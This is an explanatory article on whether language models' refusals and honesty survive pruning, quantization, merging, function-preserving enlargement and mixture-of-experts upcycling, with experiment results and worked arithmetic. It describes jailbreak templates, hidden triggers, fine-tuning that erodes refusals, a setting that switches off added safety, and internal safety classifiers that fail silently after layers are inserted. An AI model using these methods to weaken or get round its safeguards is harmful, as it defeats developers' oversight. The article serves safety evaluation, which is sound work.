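# Whether refusals, honesty and other trained behaviours survive when neural networks are enlarged, pruned or merged

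## What does it mean for a behaviour to survive a change to the network?

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, answer truthfully and otherwise behave as intended. Afterwards, the developers or anyone who has downloaded the model may change the network directly by adding neurons, deleting neurons, storing its weights (the numbers it computes with) less precisely, or averaging them with another network's. A transformation is a direct change of this kind to the weights or structure, unlike further training, in which examples drive the change. AI safety researchers have only partly worked out which trained behaviours survive a transformation, in part because few people check. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) observe in *UNICOMP* that research on compressing models has concentrated on next-word prediction and factual recall.

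### Inside a language model

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model takes in text cut into tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write a reply, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The computation depends on parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network acts on another. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

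Most large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. For each token the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer has two components that add to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately: it projects the vector up to a larger number of hidden units, passes these through a simple non-linear function and projects the result back down. With the normalisation steps left out, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the arithmetic of layer $\ell$ as

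$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h_\ell$ the stream as it leaves. Because each component only adds to the stream, a component whose output is zero changes nothing, and later layers still receive a vector of the right size if someone takes a component out. This makes it fairly easy to lengthen or shorten a trained transformer. The MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), so they are also an obvious place to add or save capacity.

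In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and so acquires its knowledge of language and the world. Instruction tuning then trains it on hundreds of thousands of questions with answers and other instructions. Safety training overlaps with this later stage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice as fine-tuning on example responses, followed by optimisation against human preferences. According to the paper, the model learns about harmful subjects during pretraining and keeps that knowledge, and safety training mainly determines whether it refuses a harmful request or answers it. If this is right, a transformation could disrupt refusal while leaving the model's knowledge, and therefore its benchmark scores, nearly unchanged.

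### Why developers alter a finished model

Large models are expensive to run, so people often transform them to use less memory or run faster. Quantization stores weights, and sometimes the intermediate values as well, with fewer bits. When von Rad and colleagues cut the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits, the file shrank from about 15 gigabytes to 5.4. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. A third method applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers hold many small subnetworks (experts), of which a router picks a few for each token. The operator runs fewer experts per token. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeStart* that this takes one line of configuration in vLLM and llama.cpp, two common programs for serving models.

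Other transformations aim to add new skills. Function-preserving growth enlarges a network without initially changing its output for any input, and further training can then use the added weights to learn something new. Layer stacking makes a network deeper by copying existing layers, usually without preserving its function. Merging combines the weights of several models without training, so that a developer can pool their specialisms while running only one model. It works best when the models descend from the same pretrained network. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that fine-tuning from a shared start changes the weights only a little and leaves each hidden unit in the same role. Averaging two unrelated networks combines units with unrelated roles.

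### Exact and approximate transformations

A transformation is exact if the new network gives the same output as the old one for every possible input, apart from rounding. The simplest case is reordering hidden units. Let $W_1$ be the weights into an MLP's hidden units, $W_2$ the weights out of them, and $P$ a matrix that only reorders. Replacing $W_1$ with $PW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^T$ moves each hidden unit together with its outgoing weights, so the output is identical. Song and Zheng count $(n!)^L$ equivalent versions of this sort for a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each. Enlarging a network can also be exact. The method in *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) duplicates an MLP's hidden values and adjusts the weights after them so that the two copies together produce the old result.

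Pruning, quantization, running fewer experts, merging and most layer stacking are approximate. The new network computes a different function, and its makers hope the difference is small where it matters. Some methods control the difference on a sample of texts called the calibration data. Wanda, a widely used pruning method, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of the input it acts on, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, show that this roughly minimises the average error of each layer on the sample. But a low average error in each layer does not guarantee a low error for the whole network, especially on a request unlike anything in the sample.

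### The behaviours at stake

This research measures refusal more than any other behaviour. Refusal means declining a request that the model's developers consider harmful, and over-refusal means declining a harmless one. Testers need to measure both, because a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal score. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of benign ones before pruning. After pruning and a round of repair training without safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of benign ones. The results for benign requests alone would suggest a large improvement.

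It is harder to tell whether honesty has survived. The truthfulness score that von Rad and colleagues use covers misinformation, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). A lower score may mean that the altered model misstates things it still represents correctly, or only that it lost the relevant knowledge during compression.

The broadest term is disposition, meaning a trained tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not ordinary tests reveal it. An extreme case is the hidden trigger, an input pattern that switches on behaviour the model does not otherwise show. Survival is therefore not always desirable, because a transformation that preserves every disposition also preserves the response to a hidden trigger.

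Capability scores are a poor guide to whether refusal survives. Von Rad and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and compression method and found almost no relation between how much general performance a model kept and how much of its safety score it kept (a rank correlation of −0.04). Truthfulness, however, tended to follow performance. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 45 quantized copies of six models with at most about 7 billion parameters. In nine copies, measured text quality improved or fell by less than two points, while refusal dropped by 12 to 68 percentage points. A developer who tested safety only when the quality tests showed a problem would have approved all nine.

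### Measuring refusal

The usual measure is the harmful compliance rate, which papers often call attack success rate. A tester sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests and a judge labels each reply:

$$\text{harmful compliance rate} = \frac{\text{number of requests with a reply judged harmful}}{\text{number of harmful requests}}$$

Potraghloo and colleagues use 472 requests from two public collections. They present each request on its own and then inside published jailbreak templates, which are wordings meant to get round a refusal. One template forbids apologies and disclaimers, and another dictates the opening words of the answer.

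The judge is nearly always a program, and the choice of program can decide the result. The crudest method searches the reply for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as compliance. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and scored the replies of three models in several ways. Phrase matching gave a compliance rate of 96.0%, while a language model instructed to check whether the reply was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. For one of the models, the researchers read the 50 final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

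Incoherent output causes a similar problem, and it matters more for altered models than for others because rough treatment often breaks them. Phrase matching counts gibberish as compliance. A judge that looks for harmful content will usually count it as safe. Elluru and colleagues separated the three outcomes when they pruned LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that takes images as well as text, and tested it on harmful inputs:

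| Share of weights removed | Coherent refusal | Incoherent output | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

The model with half its weights removed gave nonsense in place of almost half of its earlier genuine refusals. It would still rank as the safest of the three models if we measured only harmful compliance.

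Good automated judges agree with people most of the time. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a model built to label unsafe text, matched the consensus of human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies. In all five of its errors, it labelled a safe reply harmful. Even phrase matching can work well enough if researchers check it against the replies they are studying. The version in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* agreed with human labels on 92% of 240 replies and slightly undercounted refusals. But a judge's errors can still change the size of a measured effect. For one mixture-of-experts model, Potraghloo and colleagues measured a rise in harmful compliance of 18.4 points with the automated judge and 13.6 with human labels, so the conclusion held but the effect was about a quarter smaller with human labels.

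Test results also vary when the network hasn't changed. Potraghloo and colleagues reran their unmodified models with the requests in a different order, which changes how the hardware groups and rounds its calculations. The harmful compliance rate moved by up to 2.75 points. A gap of a point or two between an original and its altered copy may therefore be noise.

### Three senses of survival

A behaviour can survive a transformation in three senses, and a model may pass on one and fail on another:

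1. Ordinary use: the altered model gives the same outputs as the original on ordinary inputs now.
2. Pressure: it also gives the same outputs under jailbreaks or on rare inputs, including hidden triggers.
3. Later training: it responds to further training as the original would have done.

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain prunes a chat model so that it fits on the chain's own computers. Staff send 200 plainly worded requests for dangerous advice to the original and the pruned copy. Both refuse all 200, so the chain approves the copy. Then a customer adds a paragraph telling the model never to apologise or decline. With this addition, the original answers 8 of the 200 requests and the pruned copy answers 70. Pruning preserved the model's refusal of plain requests but weakened its refusal when the prompt told it not to decline.

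Suppose the chain had instead enlarged the model by an exact method. The enlarged copy would answer the same 8 requests as the original. Suppose the chain then trained both models on the same thousand harmless customer conversations, and afterwards the original answered 20 of the plain requests and the enlarged copy answered 90. No test of outputs before that training could have revealed the difference, because the two models' outputs were identical.

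An exact transformation preserves the network's output on every input, including jailbreaks and triggers, so it guarantees that a behaviour survives in ordinary use and under pressure. It does not guarantee that the behaviour will survive later training. An approximate transformation guarantees none of these three kinds of survival, so its effects have to be measured.

Sampling many replies to the same request can put pressure on a refusal, even without clever wording. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to an unmodified Llama 2 model. With one reply per request, their language-model judge flagged no harmful answers. With 100 replies per request, at an ordinary setting for randomness, it flagged at least one for half of the requests, although some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. If a model complies with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at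 least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$, that chance is about 60% after 90 attempts. A transformation that raised $p$ from 0.001 to 0.01 would hardly show in a single round of testing, but it would matter a good deal to a service with many users.

Two models with equal safety scores can differ widely after later training. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 256 additional safety examples and another on about 10,000. Both copies then had a harmful compliance rate of 0%. After full fine-tuning on the same 100 harmless examples, the rates were 85.7% and 59.6% respectively. Equal scores before fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence of equal durability. Because the copies differed in their training, the experiment does not show that enlarging, pruning or merging a network can cause such a difference.

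Exact transformations can change how a network responds to training. Suppose a network uses two weights, $q$ and $k$, only through their product. Doubling $q$ and halving $k$ leaves the output unchanged. But gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves each weight in proportion to the other, so one small step changes the product by an amount proportional to $q^2 + k^2$. If both weights start at 1, the rescaling raises this sum from 2 to 4.25, and the same training step changes the output more than twice as much.

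The query and key weight matrices in attention can be rescaled in this way. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, applied this rescaling to a model with 6.9 billion parameters and then fine-tuned the model on questions about hazardous biology. The original typically needed 125 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, while the rescaled copy, which computed the same function at the start, needed 225. Changing the weights without changing the function can either slow later training or speed it up. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes inserted layers that leave a model's predictions unchanged and make later training arbitrarily slow, while *ARO* (2026) discusses training methods that jump between equivalent sets of weights to learn faster.

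## How can a network be enlarged without changing anything it says?

Researchers first enlarged trained networks to save time. Training a large image classifier could take a month, and a team that wanted a bigger one usually started again from random weights. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, proposed to start the bigger network from the trained small one. They looked for weights $\theta'$ of a larger network $g$ such that

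$$g(x;\theta') = f(x;\theta) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

where $f$ is the small network and $\theta$ its weights. Earlier ways of adding layers had changed the function, so the enlarged network could start out worse than the small one and lose training time recovering. Other researchers have since adapted the idea to transformers, where they widen layers, insert new ones or turn an MLP into a set of experts.

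### Wider layers

Chen and colleagues widen a layer by copying a hidden unit along with its incoming weights, so the copy always has the same value as the original. The next layer would then receive that value twice, so they divide the outgoing weights by the number of identical units.

*Grow, Don't Overwrite* applies this to every hidden unit of a transformer's MLP. Let $W_1$ be the up-projection, $W_2$ the down-projection, and $Y = \mathrm{ReLU}(XW_1)$ the hidden values for an input $X$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The original MLP outputs $YW_2$. Two copies of the up-projection side by side produce the hidden values twice, and two halved copies of the down-projection turn them back into the old output:

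$$\begin{bmatrix} Y & Y \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} \tfrac{1}{2}W_2 \\ \tfrac{1}{2}W_2 \end{bmatrix} = \tfrac{1}{2}YW_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}YW_2 = YW_2$$

With $k$ copies, each share is $1/k$ instead of a half.

For example, suppose an MLP with one input and two hidden units has up-weights (2, −1) and down-weights (3, 5). On input 1, the up-weights give (2, −1), which ReLU turns into (2, 0), and the output is 2 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 6. The doubled network has two copies of each hidden unit and halves the down-weights. Its hidden values are (2, 0, 2, 0) and its down-weights are (1.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2.5), so the output is 3 + 0 + 3 + 0 = 6. On input −1, the original hidden values are (0, 1), and both networks give 5. The proof assumes nothing about $X$, so it holds for every input, including untested ones.

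The two shares need not be equal, as long as they add up to the old weight. In one version of the method in *Scaling Smart*, Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) add random noise to the weights leaving one copy and subtract the same noise from the weights leaving the other, so the noise cancels. Without noise, identical copies with identical outgoing weights get identical training updates and may never learn different things. Chen and colleagues also recommend noise, unless the training procedure is random enough to separate the copies, but their noise does not cancel, so the enlarged network only approximates the old one. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) likewise describes Net2Net, its main baseline for widening, as approximately function-preserving. Anyone who needs the enlarged network to compute exactly what the old one did has to find out whether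 the software added noise, and where.

Copying is not the only option. A developer can give new units any incoming weights at all and start their outgoing weights at zero, so that they have no effect yet. Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, prove that this works for six dimensions of a transformer, two of which also need a correction to existing weights:

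| What grows | New weights that start at zero | Correction to existing weights |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden units, from $p$ to $\hat p$ | Those leaving the new units | None |
| Number of attention heads | Those leaving the new head | None |
| Output size of each head | Those leaving the new entries | None |
| Length of queries and keys, from $k$ to $\hat k$ | Those producing the new key entries | Multiply key weights by $\sqrt{\hat k/k}$ |
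| Width of the residual stream, from $h$ to $\hat h$ | Those writing to the new entries, and the entries' normalisation gains | Multiply normalisation gains by $\sqrt{h/\hat h}$ |
| Number of layers | Those leaving the new layer's attention and MLP | None |

Attention scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying a query vector by a key vector and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each. Adding entries would therefore shrink the scores unless the keys were scaled up to compensate. The other correction concerns RMSNorm, a common normalisation step that divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Extra zeros lower the mean square, so without a correction the normalised values would be too large. The formula in the proof omits the tiny constant that software usually adds to the mean square to avoid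 dividing by zero. Unless the developer rescales this constant too, the match is extremely close but not exact.

Layer normalisation, an older method, also subtracts the mean. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* that this causes a problem when a developer copies only some entries of the stream. For example, copying the first two entries of (1, 2, 6) gives (1, 2, 6, 2, 1), which lowers the mean from 3 to 2.4 and changes every normalised value. Copying every entry equally often preserves the mean and the spread, but it at least doubles the width. Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022) use doubling in *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*. Their widened model amounts to two copies of the old one side by side, with the final layer's weights halved so that the copies' scores are averaged instead of added. Yao and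 colleagues allow any larger width by multiplying the new entries by zero and computing the mean and spread from the old entries alone. They then raise the multiplier to one during training.

### Extra layers

An added layer in Net2Net starts with an identity matrix, which passes every value on unchanged. This works with ReLU, because applying ReLU a second time changes nothing. It fails with some other non-linear functions, such as the logistic sigmoid, which changes a value each time it is applied.

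Transformers are easier to enlarge this way because a layer that adds zero to the residual stream changes nothing. *LLAMA PRO* (2024) lengthened LLaMA2-7B from 32 layers to 40 by inserting a new layer after every fourth. Each new layer is a copy of the one before it, except that the last matrices of its attention and MLP contain only zeros. Both components therefore output zero for any input, and a stream $h$ that enters the layer leaves it as $h + 0 + 0 = h$.

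Shen and colleagues put the zeros at the other end. They set the scale and bias of the new layer's normalisation steps to zero, along with the biases of its linear layers, so attention and the MLP receive only zeros and return only zeros. This preserves the function in GPT-2, where each layer normalises a copy of the stream and adds the result to the original:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

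Here LN stands for layer normalisation. BERT, another early transformer, normalises after the addition:

$$x' = \mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Attention}(x))$$

Yao and colleagues point out that zeroing LN in this design also zeroes $x$, so the network outputs only zeros. Zeroing the output matrices instead would not preserve the network's function either, because the new layer would still normalise the stream a second time. They therefore blend the new layer's output with its input, $c \cdot \mathrm{Layer}(x) + (1-c) \cdot x$, and start with $c = 0$, which bypasses the layer.

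Setting the normalisation weights to zero can also stop a layer from learning. LLaMA's MLP multiplies two projections of the same input. Zeroed normalisation weights make that input zero, so both projections are zero, and a small change to the weights has no first-order effect on their product. *LLAMA PRO* gives this as the reason for zeroing the output matrices instead.

Another method is to multiply everything the new layer adds by a gate, a single number that starts at zero. In *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, Lok (2026) used either gates or zeroed output matrices to grow a 12-layer model with 253 million parameters to 48 layers and 857 million parameters. Lok compared the logits of the original and enlarged models, which are the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. On a batch of text held back from training, the largest difference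 in any logit was 0.00 for both methods.

### Many experts from one MLP

Upcycling turns an ordinary transformer into a mixture-of-experts model. In the simplest version, every expert is a copy of the old MLP and the router starts with random weights. For a token $x$, the layer outputs a weighted sum over the experts that the router has chosen:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} p_i\,E_i(x)$$

If the experts $E_i$ are identical, their weighted sum equals the old output whenever the chosen weights $p_i$ sum to one. He, Khattar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* that whether they do depends on when the router applies the softmax, which converts its scores into positive weights that sum to one. If the router picks the best two of eight experts and then applies the softmax to those two, their weights sum to one and the output is unchanged. If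 it applies the softmax to all eight before picking, the two chosen weights sum to less than one. With equal scores, each weight is 1/8 and the output is a quarter of its original size.

Many recent models use a large number of small experts, which developers can make by cutting the MLP's hidden units into $N$ slices. The old MLP's output is the plain sum of what the slices produce, but the router multiplies each slice by about $1/N$. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Marco-MoE*, correct for this by multiplying the total by $N$:

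$$N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tfrac{1}{N}\,E_i(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

Once there are several copies of each slice, the router must also pick exactly one copy of every slice. If it picked two copies of one slice and none of another, the enlarged network would no longer compute the same thing as the original. He et al. give the first copies of all the slices the same router weights, the second copies another shared set, and so on. The first copies then always get equal scores, so the router picks a complete set. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes this construction as a feature of NVIDIA's training library.

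Upcycling can preserve a network's outputs exactly, but developers often prefer versions that don't. He et al. got better results after training when they applied the softmax before choosing experts, which makes the experts' total weight vary with the input. They also got better results when they spread the correction for output size across the MLP's matrices instead of applying it all to the last one. Their large model uses a squared ReLU, so multiplying both matrices by $s$ multiplies the output by $s^3$, and each matrix is therefore multiplied by the cube root of the correction.

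Jiang and colleagues use the same cube root and describe it as preserving the original model's numerical integrity. But their MLP is of the LLaMA type, and doubling the input to its non-linear function does not double the output. Their smaller model has $N = 8$, so they double each of the three matrices in a slice. This works out to a 9.6-fold increase in a hidden unit's contribution when its gate value is 1, and only a 3.5-fold increase when it is −1, instead of the intended 8-fold increase. They then replace some of the experts' weights with random numbers to help the experts specialise. The model that enters training is therefore not an exact copy of the original, and a buyer cannot tell from the word "upcycled" alone whether refusals carried over.

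### Everything carries over, including the flaws

An exact enlargement preserves the probabilities of whole replies, not just single tokens. The original and enlarged models give the first token the same probabilities. Whichever token is sampled, both models then continue from the same text, so they give the next token the same probabilities too, and so on to the end of the reply. With the same sampling settings, any given reply to a prompt is therefore equally likely from either model. This keeps the rates of refusal and over-refusal the same, with or without a jailbreak. The growth papers report loss, accuracy and logits rather than refusals, but if the logits are identical on every input at the moment of growth, the refusal rates must be identical then too.

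Enlarging a model this way also preserves its faults. Suppose a hospital enlarges a chat model that invents journal references, refuses harmless questions about medication and reveals patient notes when a prompt contains a certain string of characters. The enlarged model will do all three exactly as often, so the hospital has no more reason to trust it than the original. Growth preserves the response to the string even if the hospital doesn't know the string exists.

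Equal average performance is weaker evidence than equal outputs that growth left a network unchanged. Shen and colleagues illustrate their method with training curves on which the loss, the average prediction error, is the same just before and just after growth. An exact method must keep the loss the same, but an inexact method could also do so if it changed only the network's replies to rare requests.

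Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *μpscaling Small Models* that a small network widened without noise can match the original at every later training step if the developer rescales the optimiser's settings. But a network that always matches the original makes no use of its extra width, so they add noise to make the two differ.

### Rounding, coding errors and internal monitors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Adding zeros to a sum causes no rounding error, and halving a number stored in binary normally doesn't either. Dividing a weight by three does, and hardware may add up the terms of a larger matrix in a different order, which can also change the rounding. These errors are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one ranks first, and the replies diverge from there. Rounding also caused the small swings that Potraghloo and colleagues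 saw in unmodified models, so a small change after exact growth doesn't necessarily mean that anything went wrong.

Coding errors are a bigger worry. A programmer can forget one of the corrections for keys or normalisation gains. Chen and colleagues warn that, in networks with batch normalisation, a new unit can mistakenly get its weights from one old unit and its multiplier from another.

Some language models use a single matrix both to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to turn vectors into logits at the end. Doubling the width by copying requires repeating the matrix unchanged for the first use and with its values halved for the second, so Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, stores two separate matrices.

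If a programmer missed this and kept one shared matrix at full size, all the logits would double. The most likely token would stay the same, so replies would be identical in a test that always takes the top token. Under ordinary sampling, however, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% would become one of about 99% and 1%. If the rarer token was the start of a refusal, the model would refuse that request about once in 80 attempts instead of once in ten.

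Comparing the two models' next-token probabilities exposes such an error. Unlu measures the KL divergence between them, which is zero only if the predictions are identical. The proof already covers every input, so the comparison only has to check that the code implements it correctly. A scaling mistake changes the output for nearly every input, so a modest sample of ordinary text should reveal it without any harmful requests.

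Safety tools that read a network's internal activations can fail after enlargement even if its outputs are identical. Some developers use a small classifier to detect signs of a harmful request in the residual stream after a particular layer. Inserting layers renumbers the later ones. In the 40-layer model that *LLAMA PRO* describes, the original layer 20 becomes layer 24, and the new layer 20 passes on the output of the original layer 16. A classifier still set to layer 20 would read activations from four layers too early, and it would keep returning scores without an error message.

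Widening the residual stream causes a more obvious failure, because a classifier built for 4,096 numbers cannot accept 8,192. Samragh and colleagues widen the stream by repeating it, so the classifier can take the first half and give exactly its old scores. Widening only the MLPs leaves the stream unchanged, so the classifier needs no repair. Once training resumes, the stream's contents can change, and the developer may have to refit the classifier.

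## Do refusals last once the enlarged model is trained further or given new inputs?

Developers enlarge a model to train it further, so it usually matches the original exactly only until training first changes a weight. After that, the model's refusals depend on the training data and on which weights the developer allows to change. The proofs that an enlarged model matches the original also cover only the kinds of input the original could take. If a developer adds a component that feeds the model images or compressed text, the original has no outputs on those inputs to match.

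### Why frozen weights don't mean frozen behaviour

Ideally, an enlarged model would learn new skills in its new weights and keep its old skills in the old ones. To test this, *Grow, Don't Overwrite* doubled the MLPs of Gemma3-1B, a Google model with about one billion parameters. The researchers then trained it separately on translation, science questions, mathematical reasoning and entailment (judging whether one statement follows from another). In the main version, they froze the original weights and trained only the added ones, equal to about 60% of the original parameter count. For mathematics, they trained the whole up-projection, old and new, and froze the down-projection.

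The test of old skills was WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which the model picks which of two nouns fits a sentence. Ordinary fine-tuning on translation or entailment reduced accuracy to near zero. The enlarged model kept almost all of its accuracy and learned the new tasks at least as well. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a score near zero suggests that the fine-tuned model had stopped answering in the required form, not just lost knowledge.

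The researchers also looked for changes inside the network. They found the ten attention heads that mattered most for a task and added up the heads' average outputs into a single "function vector". They compared each trained model's vector with the original model's, using a similarity score that is 1 when two vectors point the same way. On entailment, the similarity was 0.95 for the enlarged model and 0.28 for the ordinarily fine-tuned one. The gap was narrower on translation, at 0.76 against 0.58.

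This is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't measure refusal, because WinoGrande contains nothing that a model should refuse. As with compressed models, refusal has to be tested separately, even when capability scores are good.

Freezing also can't guarantee the old behaviour, because after duplication, trainable copies produce half of every MLP output. The small MLP in the previous section gives 6 for input 1. After duplication, the active hidden unit and its copy both have a value of 2 and a down-weight of 1.5, so each contributes 3. If training changes the copy's down-weight to −1.5, the output becomes 3 − 3 = 0, even though the frozen half of the network hasn't changed.

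The same holds for whole matrices. Let $V$ be the copies' down-projection after training, and suppose that the up-projection has not changed. The MLP then outputs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}YW_2 + YV = Y\left(\tfrac{1}{2}W_2 + V\right)$$

Training can turn the bracket into any matrix $W'$ by moving $V$ to $W' - \tfrac{1}{2}W_2$. So if retraining the original down-projection could have removed the model's refusals, training the copies could too.

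If the original weights stay frozen, deleting a new layer that started with zero output restores the original network exactly, including its refusals, because the layer holds none of the old computation. Deleting the trained copies from a duplicated MLP leaves only half the old output (3 instead of 6 in the example), so the developer must also double the frozen down-weights to restore the original network.

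While the new layer is in place, however, it can change the output of every later layer, because those frozen layers read the residual stream it adds to. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* tested this setup as a comparison, freezing the original weights and training only zero-initialised layers. Performance on the old task fell sharply, and adding more layers lowered it further.

### Growth as a way to add safety

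Some researchers enlarge models to make them refuse better. In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) chose the three layers in each model whose activations best separated harmful requests from benign ones, and turned each into a small mixture of experts. Each layer kept its original MLP and gained three copies of it, called safety experts, plus a router that picks two of the four for each token. As in other exact upcycling, the enlarged model at first computes the same function as the original.

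Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers switched off the original MLPs in those layers and trained the safety experts and routers on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. In the second, they froze all the experts and trained only the routers, on the same requests and 915 benign ones, to send harmful requests to the safety experts and benign ones to the original MLP. They compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and with an enlarged model trained in a single stage:

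| Model | Training | Safe replies to jailbreaks | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 65.2% | 93.6% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| | Enlarged, one stage | 74.0% | 93.6% |
| | Enlarged, two stages | 90.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 40.4% | 96.4% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| | Enlarged, one stage | 61.6% | 82.8% |
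| | Enlarged, two stages | 72.4% | 82.0% |

The extra weights alone did not help against jailbreaks, since both enlarged models did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning after one stage of training. The large gains came with the second stage. Llama became safer without refusing more harmless requests, while Qwen's refusals of harmless requests rose from about 4% to 18%. The safety scoring was also lenient, because the judge rated harm from 1 to 5 and the researchers counted every reply below 5 as safe.

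The operator can adjust the balance with a setting called the safety temperature. At zero, the balance favours the original MLPs so strongly that Sun and colleagues treat the result as the original model. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware could therefore turn off the added safety.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, used a single zero-output layer. They copied a model's first layer, set its output matrices to zero and placed it before all the others. They then trained only this layer, using pairs of better and worse answers. At run time, the software computes the next-token logits both with the new layer ($z_{\text{new}}$) and without it ($z_{\text{old}}$) and mixes them:

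$$z = \lambda z_{\text{new}} + (1-\lambda) z_{\text{old}}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ restores the model from before the layer was added. At $\lambda = 1$, Qwen2.5-7B followed open-ended instructions about as well as a copy with every weight trained. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, rose from 56.37 to 58.44. But its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.22 to 72.71, even though every original weight was frozen. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.6 points on the same problems, so the side effects of an added layer are hard to predict. None of the study's benchmarks measures refusal.

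### Equal outputs, different futures

Duplicating hidden units, like rescaling attention weights, changes how a model responds to later training. Take one active hidden unit with input $x$, value $h$ and down-weight $w$. A small step of plain gradient descent changes the output in proportion to

$$h^2 + w^2x^2$$

where the first term comes from changing the down-weight and the second from changing the up-weight. After duplication there are two units with down-weights of $w/2$, and the sum becomes

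$$2h^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2x^2$$

In the example, $x = 1$, $h = 2$ and $w = 3$. The total change is 4 + 9 = 13 in the original and 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 in the duplicated network. Most of it comes from the up-weight in the original (9) but from the down-weights in the duplicated network (8). Changing an up-weight can alter which inputs activate a unit, while changing a down-weight alters only what the active unit contributes. Two models could therefore learn the same thing from a training example and still come to differ on other requests, including harmful ones. The rescaled optimiser settings of Ma and colleagues would remove this difference in where the change occurs.

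Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, show how large such a hidden difference can be for refusals. They took a partly trained model with one billion parameters, OLMo-2-1B, and continued its pretraining on 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. After the same instruction tuning, the two versions scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and capability.

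The researchers next trained both versions on the same general preference data, which did not target refusal. The web version's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety version's by 24.0. In a separate test, they used reinforcement learning to teach both versions to find greatest common divisors. The two learned the task equally well, but the web version's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety version's by 6.1. Most of the protection disappeared when other web text followed the safety text in pretraining.

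The effect may be small in fully trained models. It shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the researchers started from a checkpoint already trained on four trillion tokens. The safety version also refused more harmless requests. The two versions differed in data but not in size, so the study can't show whether growth makes refusals more or less durable.

An exact transformation can be designed to make later merging fail. In *Disrupting Model Merging*, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) wanted to stop other people from merging a published model into their own. They reordered its MLP units and rescaled its attention weights, which left its outputs the same but moved its weights far from those of related models. A Llama 2 model that classified emotions scored 99.8% with or without this protection. After merging with another Llama 2 model, it scored 97.6% without the protection and 21.4% with it.

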